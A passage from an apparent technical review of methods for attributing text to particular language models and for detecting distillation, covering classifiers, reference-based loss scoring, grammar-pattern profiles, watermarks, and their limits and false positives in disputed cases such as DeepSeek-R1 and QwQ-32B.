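| Same kinds of text, new versions | 72.0% | 84.3% |
| New kinds of text, new versions | 65.3% | 74.3% |

A new version of a model caused far more errors in identifying the model than a new subject did. McGovern and colleagues had found the same pattern in detecting machine-generated text, where performance held up on new subjects but dropped on unseen models.

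Ko and colleagues argue that an ordinary classifier can rely on whatever cue separates the model families in its training examples, even if that cue disappears in the next version of a model. ATLAS reduces this problem by learning to predict each family's text instead of learning only what separates the families. It adds a small set of trained parameters for each family to a single language model, then checks which set best predicts the tokens of a new text. It also limits the influence of any one token.

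Identifying an individual model is harder than identifying its family. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) examines texts that models wrote with almost no prompt. A logistic regression on embeddings identified the family 80.4 percent of the time, but the individual model only 49.6 percent. In tests by Modarres and colleagues, two Llama models could be told apart with 61 to 72 percent accuracy when all the evidence was combined, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

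### Naming an author without a list

An ordinary classifier has to choose from its list of candidates, even if another model wrote the text. Its probabilities add up to 1, so a high probability for one candidate may mean only that the others fit worse. When Sun and colleagues left Grok off the list, the classifier attributed most of Grok's responses to ChatGPT.

Current chat models can attempt the task without a list or special training. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 companies. They then asked five models to name the author of each text. The table shows how often each named the right company and how often it named the exact model.

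| Model naming the author | Company, for texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Company, for texts from the other eight | Exact model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Fable 5.2 named the wrong company for about 40 percent of all the texts. It often credited other companies' models to Anthropic or OpenAI, so the 99.8 percent figure does not make an answer of "Anthropic" almost certainly right. Fable 5.2 identified the exact version for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, usually naming an older model from the same company instead.

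The models also explained their answers, associating GPT with hedged claims and a missing comma before the last item in a list, Claude with dry wit and spaces around dashes, and Gemini with stacked adjectives and invented quotations. These explanations agreed well, but a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

### Whether models are becoming more alike

If all models came to write alike, these methods would stop working. Patel, Crossman and colleagues looked for such a trend in 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 (*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, 2026). They measured the distance between embeddings of answers that different companies' models gave to the same prompts, where a smaller distance means more similar answers. When the prompts asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. For a broader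 set of open-ended requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

Such distances are easy to misread, since two answers to the same question resemble each other whoever wrote them. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to an influential earlier claim that models are strikingly uniform. That claim rested on comparing answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, and by that standard almost any two answers to the same prompt would look alike.

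Qiu and colleagues used a better comparison, the distance between two answers by the same model to the same prompt. Across 18 models, the average embedding distance was 0.10 within a model, 0.18 between models and 0.90 for random pairs of answers, so the models were very similar by this measure. For the way answers end, the corresponding distances were 0.10, 0.30 and 0.33, so different models' closings differed almost as much as those of random pairs.

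They also compared 15 open models from five families, one per family for each year from 2024 to 2026. The embedding distance between models fell by 10 percent, which matches the trend Patel and colleagues reported. But differences in closings grew by 169 percent, in openings by 85 percent and in vocabulary richness by 78 percent. Each model also became more consistent with itself. The distance between models in how common their words were rose from 1.4 times the distance within a model in 2024 to 2.3 times in 2026.

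The two trends are compatible, because models can become more alike in content even as their styles grow more distinctive. More distinctive styles should make recognition easier, since classifiers rely heavily on wording, openings and closings. Qiu and colleagues studied mainly small open models, so this trend in style may not hold for the largest commercial ones. Still, Desai and colleagues' nearly perfect results for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show no sign that those companies' styles have merged.

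### How much text, and what kind

Very short texts can be informative if they include the beginning of an answer. Sun and colleagues' classifier identified chat models about half the time from the first token alone, and its accuracy levelled off after about 256 tokens. Short passages are much harder to attribute once someone has edited them. After Modarres and colleagues paraphrased and stripped the responses, accuracy was about 22 percent with 50 words from the beginning or middle and 27 percent with 50 words from the end, compared with about 50 percent for the full responses.

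Recognition depends as much on the task as on the length of the text. Modarres and colleagues trained a classifier on three sets of prompts and tested it on a fourth, which contained five kinds of task. Chance accuracy is again 12.5 percent.

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Argument or advice | 95% |
| Creative writing | 88% |
| Explanation | 85% |
| Combining supplied sources | 39% |
| Rewriting a supplied text | 36% |

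In the last two tasks, the prompt supplies much of the content and wording, which leaves the model fewer choices. Watermarks are also weaker in predictable text for the same reason.

Changing the language also removes much of the evidence. A classifier that Modarres and colleagues trained on English answers was only 39 percent accurate on unedited answers the same models had written in Chinese. This was a harder test than Sun and colleagues' translation experiment, in which the classifier also trained on Chinese translations.

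## How unmarked habits pass to students and identify the teacher

Students absorb a teacher's unplanned habits as well as its watermarks. Sun and colleagues showed this with a pair of experiments.

In the first, they fine-tuned two base models from different companies, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on UltraChat, a collection of dialogues written by ChatGPT. Before this training, a classifier could tell the two models' text apart 96.5 percent of the time. Afterwards, accuracy fell to 59.8 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

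In the second, they had the Llama and Gemma assistants answer the same UltraChat prompts and fine-tuned one copy of the Qwen2.5 7B base model on each set of answers. A classifier told the two students apart 98.9 percent of the time.

Neither result would be convincing alone, but together they leave little room for other explanations. The first pair of students might have become alike because training on any dialogue makes base models sound like assistants. But the second pair, the Qwen students, also trained on dialogue and stayed almost perfectly distinguishable. They had the same starting weights, size, tokenizer and prompts, so the main difference between them was which model wrote the answers. They might also have differed by chance, since no two training runs end in quite the same place. But chance differences are much too small to explain 98.9 percent, judging by Suzuki and colleagues'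 models, which differed only in their random seed and were hard to tell apart.

The starting model still leaves some trace, since 59.8 percent is above chance. The classifiers were trained on the students' own text, so their results show that the students differ from each other but aren't direct evidence that each student resembles its teacher.

### From training data to generated text

Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a classifier on collections of web pages and tested it on text generated by models trained on those collections. Developers use these collections, mostly written by people, to train base models. The pages all come from the same public archive, Common Crawl, but each collection's makers extracted and filtered them differently.

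These small choices leave traces that people barely notice. Two machine-learning researchers studied examples from the C4 and FineWeb collections, then sorted 100 new texts by collection with 63 percent accuracy. A small classifier reached 88 percent.

The main test used three other models, each trained on a single collection: Falcon-7B on RefinedWeb, DCLM-7B on DCLM-Baseline, and a 1.8-billion-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu. Mansour and Heckel generated 8,192 texts from each model, giving it only one opening token per text. Their classifier, trained only on the original web pages, matched 89.15 percent of the generated texts to the right collection, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing. It scored 89.76 percent on unseen pages from the collections themselves.

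Part of this fingerprint is easy to explain. DCLM-Baseline often has blank lines between sentences because of the program that extracted its text, and FineWeb-Edu consists mainly of educational and scientific pages. A model trained on science pages will write about science. The experiment therefore shows that a model reproduces the mixture of format, wording and subject in its training data, but doesn't separate the effects of the three.

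The same classifiers can give a rough estimate of that mixture. Mansour and Heckel took two public models with known training mixtures, one with four sources and one with seven, and used classifiers to sort the models' freely generated text by source. The shares came close to the true proportions for most sources. For the four-source model, a classifier trained to distinguish all seven sources assigned almost no text to scientific papers or the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which were absent from the model's training data. It assigned some text to C4, which was also absent, because C4 overlaps with the general web pages in that data.

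They also ran a small distillation experiment, fine-tuning the Qwen2.5 7B assistant on GPT-4o's answers to 30,000 prompts. The student became more like its teacher but remained distinguishable from it. On new prompts, a classifier could tell the original Qwen from GPT-4o 97.4 percent of the time, but the fine-tuned version only 79.8 percent of the time.

### Grammar as a clue to the teacher

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) found that choosing the candidate whose text is most similar to the student's fails to identify the teacher. They trained students from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the outputs of five possible teachers: two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral 7B, Mixtral and Gemma 2 9B. The tasks were summarising, answering questions with reasoning, and following general instructions.

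Overlap in wording hardly helped identify the teacher. In one comparison on science questions, a student of the 8-billion-parameter Llama had a similarity score of 0.54 with its true teacher, but 0.56 with both the larger Llama and Mixtral. Across the experiments, similarity scores separated the true teacher from the others with an average AUC of about 0.52. (AUC is the probability that a true teacher scores higher than a false one, so 0.5 is chance.) Picking the candidate that best predicted the student's text (the one with the lowest perplexity) did not help either. Gemma, for example, had a much higher perplexity on its own student's film-review summaries than one would expect of the teacher.

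Shared subject matter hides differences in style, so Wadhwa and colleagues looked at grammar. They replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "The results were clear" and "The roads were good" both become determiner, noun, verb, adjective. They collected the 50 most common patterns of four labels in the teachers' text, trained a logistic regression to identify the teacher from these patterns, and applied it to the students' text. For comparison, they trained classifiers on sequences of one to four words and fine-tuned BERT, an older language model. The table gives the accuracies from the paper's main results, where guessing would give 20 percent.

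| Task | Grammar patterns | Word sequences | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical papers (PubMed) | 71% | 68% | 55% |
| Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 69% | 56% | 44% |
| Summaries of news (CNN/Daily Mail) | 60% | 58% | 46% |
| Questions about physical relationships (QuaRel) | 59% | 50% | 35% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 55% | 56% | 51% |
| Summaries of film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 54% | 44% | 40% |
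| Science questions (OpenbookQA) | 51% | 48% | 38% |

The paper's running text gives somewhat different figures, such as 68 percent instead of 71 for PubMed, so small gaps between columns mean little. Grammar did clearly better than word sequences on three of the seven tasks. Word sequences did far better here than in the similarity scores, probably because a classifier can learn which sequences separate the teachers and ignore the rest.

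Wadhwa and colleagues say it is unclear how useful these accuracies are in practice. Their classifier, like other ordinary classifiers, cannot rule out all the candidate teachers, and the students were not trained further, which might have weakened the patterns.

### Comparing the student with its earlier self

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify the teacher from how training changed the student. It measures how much better the student predicts each candidate teacher's text than a reference model does. The reference is ideally the student as it was before distillation.

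The tester first sends a set of prompts to every candidate teacher and collects the answers. The tester then runs each answer through both the student and the reference, and computes

score = ℓ_R − ℓ_S

where ℓ_R is the reference's average loss per token on that answer and ℓ_S is the student's. A positive score means that the student predicts the text better. The candidate with the highest average score is the likely teacher. The prompts can differ from those in the student's training data, so the test is unsupervised, but it needs open-model access to the student and the reference. From the candidates it needs only text.

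Suppose the tester has three candidate teachers. Model A writes plain textbook solutions, Model B writes terse notes that drop subjects and articles, and Model C writes out its thinking at length.

| Candidate | Reference's loss | Student's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| B | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Training has changed the student most on B's text, which suggests that B is the teacher. B's score of 0.40 means that the student gives B's tokens a probability about 1.5 times as high as the reference does (e^0.40), averaged geometrically. The student's loss alone would point to A, because it is lowest on A's text. But A's text is textbook prose, which nearly every model predicts easily, and the reference had a low loss on it too. Subtracting the student's loss from the reference's removes whatever makes a text easy or hard for both models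 and leaves the effect of the training between them.

The compression-based correction in Sander and colleagues' membership test is too crude here, because a program that looks for repeated strings cannot measure how likely the text already was under a particular model.

### Controlled students and public models

Rawat and colleagues tested the score on students whose teachers they knew. To make each student, they fine-tuned one of four small models (Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen2.5 1.5B or Qwen2.5 3B) on about 1,000 answers from one of three teachers (Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 8B or OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B). The prompts came from either OpenMathInstruct-2 or s1, two collections of mainly mathematics and reasoning problems. Of the 24 students, they kept the 19 that had improved at mathematics. They tested each student with the collection it had not trained on, and included Gemma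 3 27B as a fourth candidate teacher, though it had taught none of the students.

The table shows how many students each method traced to the right teacher.

| Method | Llama's 7 students | Qwen3's 6 students | gpt-oss's 6 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of word sequences | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Student's loss alone | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Student's loss, adjusted by compression | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Student's loss compared with the reference's | 7 | 6 | 6 |

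Two of the simpler methods appear to identify Llama's students perfectly, but a method that labeled almost every student as Llama's would get the same result. Only the comparison with a reference worked for all three teachers.

It also worked after very little training. Rawat and colleagues saved copies of a Qwen2.5 1.5B student every 16 examples. Whichever of the three teachers was used, it ranked first after 32 examples and stayed first until the end. Sander and colleagues' watermark tests needed far more marked text, but the two are not equivalent because Rawat and colleagues' reference was the exact model from which training began. This made even a tiny movement towards the teacher visible. An outside tester may not have a copy of that starting model.

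The subject of the prompts mattered little. With programming tasks in place of mathematics, the method still identified all 19 teachers.

Rawat and colleagues also tested seven public models whose teacher was known. Six are the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, and researchers trained the seventh, s1.1-32B, on R1's reasoning traces. The ten candidate teachers included three Claude models and OpenAI's o1 and o3. R1 ranked first for all seven students with both prompt collections, although the testers did not know the prompts, filters or settings DeepSeek used to produce its training data.

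The p-values for these results are between about 10⁻²⁰⁰ and 10⁻¹³⁸ for the public models. The test counts how often the true teacher ranks first on individual prompts, and its null hypothesis is that all candidates are equally likely to rank first. But one candidate could consistently rank first even for a model that never trained on any candidate's text. The p-values therefore show that the ranking is consistent across prompts, but not that distillation caused it.

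### Hidden reasoning and other obstacles

When Rawat and colleagues hid R1's reasoning traces and scored only its final answers, the method did not identify the teacher of any of the public students.

The lengths of the texts help to explain this. R1's responses to the s1 prompts averaged about 5,100 words, with fewer than 300 in the final answer. The researchers cut every text off at 2,048 tokens, so in the successful tests they must have scored mostly the opening of R1's reasoning, and often none of the final answer. The students had learned to begin with a long reasoning trace, so an answer without one is unlike anything they were trained to write.

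This limit affects outsiders more than the teacher's owner, who can always produce the full traces. The test is also less likely to fail if the distiller saw only what the tester can see. In a separate experiment, four students trained on o1's summaries and answers, which are all that OpenAI's API returns, showed a recognisable habit of o1.

The o1 and o3 models often use symbols outside ASCII, the basic set of 128 characters that covers English letters, digits and common punctuation. Rawat and colleagues replaced each such symbol in o1's text with a numeric code and measured how much the student's loss rose relative to the reference's. The rise was between 0.057 and 0.073 for the four o1 students, and at most 0.037 for nine models that nobody expected to be distilled from o1. Three of those nine still gave statistically significant results, so the size of the gap is more informative than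 its p-value. The experiment used only 100 prompts, and Rawat and colleagues treat the habit as a supporting clue.

Obvious habits like this are common. All 200 Llama 3.3 70B responses that the researchers checked contained headings such as "Step 1", about seven per response, and a third of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's contained "Let's solve this step by step". A teacher's owner or a distiller can easily suppress such phrases with a prompt, which also weakens the reference-based method. When the researchers changed Llama's style with a detailed template that the tester did not know about, the method identified the teacher of only two of the four students. This rose to three when they first showed each candidate teacher a few of the student's answers so that it would write in a similar style.

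The choice of reference also matters. For students built from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, an older and larger Llama assistant worked as well as the original, but base models without assistant training did not. With a base model as the reference, the method still recognised Llama as a teacher but never recognised gpt-oss. This is probably because Meta's assistant training gives all its assistants common habits. Compared with a base model, every student built on a Llama assistant has moved towards Llama's style, whichever model taught it last.

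### Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher

So far, the tester has known that one of the candidates was the teacher. In a real investigation, there may have been no distillation, or the teacher may be missing from the list, but some candidate will still have the highest score. Rawat and colleagues therefore also measure the *margin*, the gap between the two highest average scores. In the example above, it is 0.40 − 0.10, or 0.30. The margin should be large if the list includes the teacher and small if it doesn't. The tester reports distillation only if the margin is significantly above a threshold for two prompt collections and the same candidate scores highest on both.

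The threshold is difficult to choose. The researchers tested each of the 19 students with both prompt collections, once with its teacher on the list and once without, which gave 76 cases and a 50 percent chance of guessing right. Using the margin, they classified 83 percent of cases correctly when they set the threshold with students built on other starting models, but 60.5 percent when they set it with students of other teachers.

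The next table shows the full test, which requires both collections to agree. A false detection occurs when the true teacher is not on the list but the test identifies one of the listed candidates as the teacher.

| True teacher | Students detected | False detections, teacher used in setting the threshold | False detections, teacher not used |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
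| Qwen3 8B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The size of the margin depends mostly on the teacher. Learning to write long reasoning traces changes a student a great deal, so gpt-oss and Qwen3 leave large margins. Llama leaves small margins because it writes ordinary solutions, which the students could already predict fairly well. A threshold low enough to identify Llama's students will match some of the other students to the wrong teacher when their real teacher is not among the candidates, while one suited to reasoning teachers will miss Llama's students. This explanation is based on only three teachers, as Rawat and colleagues acknowledge.

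The test's accuracy on the public models depended heavily on the threshold. The threshold that worked best for the 19 laboratory students gave the right verdict in only 15 of 28 cases for the R1 students. When the researchers refitted it for each R1 student using the others, the margin gave the right verdict in 26 of 28. The full test detected six of the seven models and made no false accusations when R1 was off the list. But refitting requires several known students of the same teacher, which an investigator will rarely have. This matters for the verdicts on QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, which the researchers also scored without knowing whether anyone had distilled them from another model.

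*Poster* (2026), a preliminary study, proposes a test with a more useful null hypothesis. The tester trains many *shadow models*, some on the teacher's reasoning and some on independently written solutions to the same problems, and measures how well each predicts the teacher's text. The p-value then estimates how often an independently trained model would match the teacher as closely as the suspect does. The drawback is that all these shadow models must resemble the suspect.

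### Tracing single sentences

The same kind of comparison can show which parts of a student's writing reflect the teacher's influence. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) had three public students, including two of DeepSeek's, answer difficult mathematics and science questions. They then computed the probability of each sentence under the student, the teacher and the student's original version, as the geometric average of its token probabilities.

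The researchers attribute a sentence to the teacher if the teacher gives it a much higher probability than the original model does, and to what the student learned before distillation if the original model gives it the higher probability. If the two probabilities are similar, the sentence is *shared* when distillation left its probability in the student unchanged, and *boosted* when distillation changed that probability, usually by raising it.

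Sentences from the teacher appeared in answers to these new questions, most often near the beginning, where the student restates the problem and plans its approach. Together with boosted sentences, they made up more than 70 percent of the text on average. Either model might have written the boosted sentences before distillation, so some of what looks like a teacher's habit in a student is one the student already had and training made more frequent.

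### Tests that need only generated text

Rawat and colleagues' method doesn't work with closed-model access or without a suitable earlier version of the student. Two other methods from 2026 use only generated text and replace the earlier version with a different reference.

Ko and colleagues adapted their ATLAS method to identify a student's teacher. For each text from a student, they measured how much better ATLAS's GPT, Claude and Gemini versions predicted it than the unadapted language model did. They then adjusted the three results using text from Mistral and Llama models, so that a version would gain no advantage from fitting all text well.

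The test covered six public students, two for each of the three teacher families, built on different base models. For every student, the method attributed most of the texts, between 63.3 and 93.6 percent, to the true teacher's family. It matched both students of GPT to GPT, though one had started as Qwen3 8B and the other as Llama 3.1 8B, which again suggests that the habits come from the training text.

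ATLAS can also reject a text if no family's version predicts it better than the unadapted model. It rejected 0.6 to 30.2 percent of the students' texts, compared with 68.2 and 74.6 percent of the texts from two models with no reported distillation from these families. ATLAS still matched at least a quarter of the texts from each of those two models to one of the three families, so a few matching texts are weak evidence of distillation.

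Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, returned to grammar. Their method, SCOUT, works in three steps.

1. **Profiles.** The tester sends the same prompts to the student and all the candidates, replaces words with parts of speech, and counts patterns of three to five labels. The average counts over all of a candidate's answers form its profile. The tester drops the 15 percent of patterns that vary least between candidates.
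2. **Distances.** The tester measures how far the student's answers lie from each profile.
3. **Calibration.** For each candidate, the tester subtracts the average distance between that candidate and the other candidates, and divides by the spread of those distances.

The third step corrects for candidates whose style is close to everyone's. Suppose a student is a distance of 0.30 from candidate A and 0.35 from candidate B, so A seems closer. The other candidates average 0.28 from A and 0.45 from B, with a spread of 0.05 in both cases. The student's calibrated distance is (0.30 − 0.28)/0.05, or +0.4, for A and (0.35 − 0.45)/0.05, or −2.0, for B. Compared with an unrelated model, the student is slightly further from A and much closer to B.

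The patterns often reflect habits a reader can see. Qwen3 8B repeatedly writes "let me", Llama 3.3 numbers its steps, and gpt-oss leaves out subjects and articles, as in "Need third". Jang and colleagues counted each candidate teacher's ten most typical patterns in students' answers to new prompts. The candidate's own students used them most, whatever model they started from.

They also asked whether habits survive later training, which earlier tests had left open. They collected 12 public models that other groups had built from two of DeepSeek's R1 students. Ten had gone through reinforcement learning or similar training without more text from R1, and two had been trained on more R1 answers. The table shows how many of the 12 each method traced to R1 when choosing among ten candidates.

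| Method | OpenMathInstruct | s1 | OASST1 conversations | Dolly conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rawat and colleagues, reference from before distillation | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Rawat and colleagues, reference from after distillation | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| SCOUT | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

R1's habits were still present in all 12 models, and SCOUT found them even in conversations. With only five prompts, it traced an average of 10.7 of the 12 models on mathematics and 11.7 on Dolly.

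The second row shows what happens if a tester picks the wrong reference. A reference model that has already learned from R1 predicts R1's text well, so the subtraction removes the trace the tester is looking for and leaves only the effects of later training. A tester who doesn't know when the distillation happened could easily make this mistake.

Later training cannot explain the failure on conversations in the first row, because the reference-based method also failed to identify R1 as the teacher of both original students on OASST1, and of one of them on Dolly. The cause may be that the references were base models specialised in mathematics. Learning to hold a conversation would make a student better at predicting every assistant's text, so R1 would not stand out.

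SCOUT also identified the wrong teacher less often. In new experiments, it detected 18 of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation, and it identified no one as the teacher when the true teacher was not among the candidates. Rawat and colleagues' method detected 11 of the mathematics students and 13 of the conversation students. It wrongly identified a candidate as the teacher in three and five cases, respectively, even when the threshold had been set with students of the same teacher.

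In thirteen public training histories, covering five teachers, the models moved towards their teacher's grammar on mathematics prompts as soon as they were distilled, and they remained closer to it than at the start through every later stage that Jang and colleagues could check. They found the same in Dream-7B, a *diffusion* language model, which fills in the words of a text over several passes, not necessarily from left to right. Its training data included answers from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it moved towards both.

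All 12 descendants share one teacher, R1, whose drawn-out reasoning, full of "Wait" and "Hmm", may be easier to trace than most styles. When Jang and colleagues added models closely related to the teacher to the list of candidates, SCOUT identified the exact teacher far less often. When they fine-tuned students further on answers from a different source, sometimes none of the methods they tried could recover the first teacher. A student can therefore lose its first teacher's habits by learning new ones, so a test that finds no teacher does not rule one out.

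## What a detected trace proves about a model's training

An accusation of distillation usually combines four claims: that the student resembles the teacher, that it trained on text the teacher wrote, that its developer got this text directly from the teacher, and that the developer did so deliberately. Some of these claims can be true when others are false. If a web crawler collects ChatGPT answers that people posted on a forum, a model trained on the crawled data learns from ChatGPT's text, even though its developer neither requested that text nor meant to use it. A developer who buys old Claude conversations from a reseller uses Claude's text deliberately but doesn't get it directly from Claude.

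| Claim | Evidence that can support it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The student resembles the teacher | Classifiers and similarity scores | – |
| It trained on the teacher's text | A keyed watermark test, or a comparison with an earlier version if controls rule out other causes | Resemblance alone |
| The text came directly from the teacher | Account records, or a key that marked only certain accounts' text | A key that marks all the teacher's output |
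| The developer used it deliberately | Account records, payments, the prompts themselves | Any test of the model alone |

### Resemblance and its other causes

Sun and colleagues added Phi-4, a small Microsoft model trained on a large amount of generated text, to their five chat models. To measure resemblance among the six, they trained a classifier on answers from five of the models and then gave it answers from the sixth, repeating this with each model left out in turn.

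The classifier attributed 82.8 percent of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, where an even spread would give 20 percent. It also strongly favored ChatGPT when classifying Claude's and Gemini's answers. But the closest available match may not be very close. A classifier trained on both Grok and ChatGPT told their answers apart 97.7 percent of the time.

The scores also don't show which model influenced which. The test attributed 55.9 percent of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4 when ChatGPT was left out, and 76.0 percent of DeepSeek's answers to Phi-4 when DeepSeek was left out. ChatGPT's model, GPT-4o, came out seven months before Phi-4, so it is very unlikely to have learned its style from Phi-4. Phi-4 may have learned from ChatGPT, or both may have learned from a common source, but the test can't distinguish these cases.

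Sun and colleagues note that developers' training data overlap heavily, with Common Crawl, Wikipedia and Stack Overflow in wide use. Since late 2022, the web has also filled with chatbot text, much of it from ChatGPT, so a model can pick up ChatGPT's habits from a general crawl. That might explain why three companies' models resemble ChatGPT more than one another. Developers also train their assistants in similar ways, rewarding polite, thorough and well-organised answers, which could produce similar styles independently. ChatGPT may also have the most average style in the group. Jang and colleagues' SCOUT method corrects for candidates that resemble all the other models, but the left-out-model test does not.

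Comparing a student with its earlier version rules out some of these explanations, because both versions usually learned from many of the same web pages. Other changes between the versions could still explain the trace, such as a newer crawl with more chatbot text or a new round of reinforcement learning.

### Three disputed models

Rawat and colleagues applied their reference-based method to three models whose developers have not fully disclosed the training data. They call the results a preliminary exploration that cannot support definitive conclusions. They had validated the method only on students that learned from one teacher in their last stage of training. The three models may instead have had several teachers at several stages, and the candidate teachers may have learned from one another. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which helped fund the study and has accused DeepSeek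 of distillation.

The clearest result is for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. With the preview version as the reference, DeepSeek-R1 ranked first on both problem collections, well ahead of the next candidate. The dates also fit, since the preview came out in November 2024, R1 in January 2025, and the full QwQ-32B in March. However, the list contained few plausible alternatives. Some candidates, such as gpt-oss and the two Claude Opus models, did not exist when QwQ-32B came out, and of those that did, only R1 offered long reasoning traces in full. R1 might still have ranked first if Alibaba had developed a similar reasoning style through its own reinforcement learning.

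For DeepSeek-R1, the top candidates were OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview. The reference model was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, an early and much smaller base model, so the comparison reflects almost everything DeepSeek changed between the two, including the switch from a base model to a reasoning assistant. Base models were also unreliable references for assistants in Rawat and colleagues' controlled experiments.

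OpenAI's gpt-oss models had no suitable earlier version, so the researchers used GPT-2 XL, from 2019, which they warn is unlikely to be reliable. R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest, while o1 ranked low, perhaps because OpenAI hides o1's full reasoning. But OpenAI made both o1 and gpt-oss, so if some of R1's habits came from o1, gpt-oss could resemble R1 without having trained on any of R1's text.

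The researchers also applied their o1 symbol test, which replaces o1's non-ASCII symbols with numeric codes and measures how much a model's loss rises relative to the reference model's.

| Model | Reference | Rise in relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| Four students trained on o1's text | Their own starting models | 0.057 to 0.073 |
| Gemma 3 12B assistant, a control | Gemma 2 9B assistant | 0.037 |
| Two Gemma 3 27B models, controls | Gemma 2 27B models | 0.007 |
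| Gemma 2 9B assistant, a control | Gemma 1.1 7B assistant | −0.073 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 0.937 |
| gpt-oss-120B | GPT-2 XL | 0.831 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.321 |

DeepSeek-R1's figure is more than ten times that of any known o1 student, but the controls show how much the measure can move for other reasons. All three Gemma 3 controls gave weak but statistically significant signals. The Gemma 2 assistant's shift was as large as those of o1's students, but in the opposite direction. Every control had a reference from the generation just before it, so the controls don't show how large a gap to expect from a reference as distant as DeepSeek-MoE-16B or GPT-2 XL.

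Replacing GPT-2 XL with the smaller gpt-oss model as the reference cut the gap for gpt-oss-120B by more than half, so the choice of reference clearly matters. If both gpt-oss models inherited o1's trace, the subtraction should have cancelled most of it, yet the remaining gap is still over four times as large as the gap for any known o1 student. Some of it probably reflects other differences between the models, such as size, so the symbols are at most supporting evidence.

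### What a watermark rules out

A keyed watermark makes coincidence much easier to rule out, because the key picks the favoured tokens at random. If the owner has also checked the key on models that weren't trained on marked text, a very small p-value is strong evidence that the student was, but it doesn't show how the marked text got into the training data.

The student may have trained on web pages that people wrote with the teacher's help, on someone else's dataset, or on the output of another student that had learned the mark. Such chains are realistic. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American startup, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. If Kimi had learned some habits from Claude, Inkling could have learned them too, even if its developers never prompted Claude.

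A trace is also harder to interpret when one model writes the training text and a second rewrites it. Rawat and colleagues don't know whether their method would then identify the first model, the second, some mixture of the two or neither.

### When innocent models have seen marked text

Sander and colleagues test the null hypothesis that the suspect model never trained on the teacher's output. When they published the test in early 2024, it was reasonable to assume this was true of an innocent model, because hardly any marked text was in circulation. Google has since marked Gemini's answers at scale, and Anthropic has marked Claude's answers worldwide since August 2026. People publish those answers, and new web crawls will collect them. A developer who trains on such a crawl will use marked text without ever dealing with Google or Anthropic. A significant test result would then correctly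 show that the model trained on marked text, but it would no longer distinguish distillers from other developers.

Suppose a green list covers half the vocabulary, and ordinary web training raises a model's green share from 50 to 50.1 percent, while distillation raises it to 51 percent. After a million scored tokens, the z-score is 2 for the web-trained model and 20 for the distilled one. After 9 million, even the web-trained model has a z-score of 6, which corresponds to a p-value of about one in a billion.

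The owner could still separate the two models by testing against 50.1 percent instead of 50. But the key doesn't determine that figure, so the owner would have to estimate it from other models of the same period. Tests based on unplanned habits have the same weakness. So does the ranking test in *Watermark Basins*, because its decoy keys never marked any text on the web.

The size of this background is unknown. It may be tiny, because SynthID-Text as published uses four-token windows, which students learn poorly. An owner can also avoid the problem by using a separate key for particular text. Xu and colleagues expect providers to use their mark only when a request looks like distillation, and little of the resulting text should end up on public web pages.

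OpenAI's watermark is a special case because it is optional for customers who use its API. Someone who collected answers in bulk through the API would probably receive unmarked text. Finding the watermark in a student model would therefore suggest training on published ChatGPT answers or resold conversations more than on answers collected directly.

A distiller can remove inherited marks and still keep what the student learned from the teacher, as Pan, Liu and colleagues found in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025). People other than the key's owner can imitate a mark, so finding one doesn't prove that the owner generated the text.

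### Why a negative result covers so little

A student model learns a trace only from the text it trained on, so a test on another subject mostly scores predictions that distillation hardly changed. When *Watermark Basins* tested students trained on mathematics with general chat, the new test's detection rate was no higher than its 1 percent false positive rate, so a negative result there gave no evidence about whether a model had been distilled.

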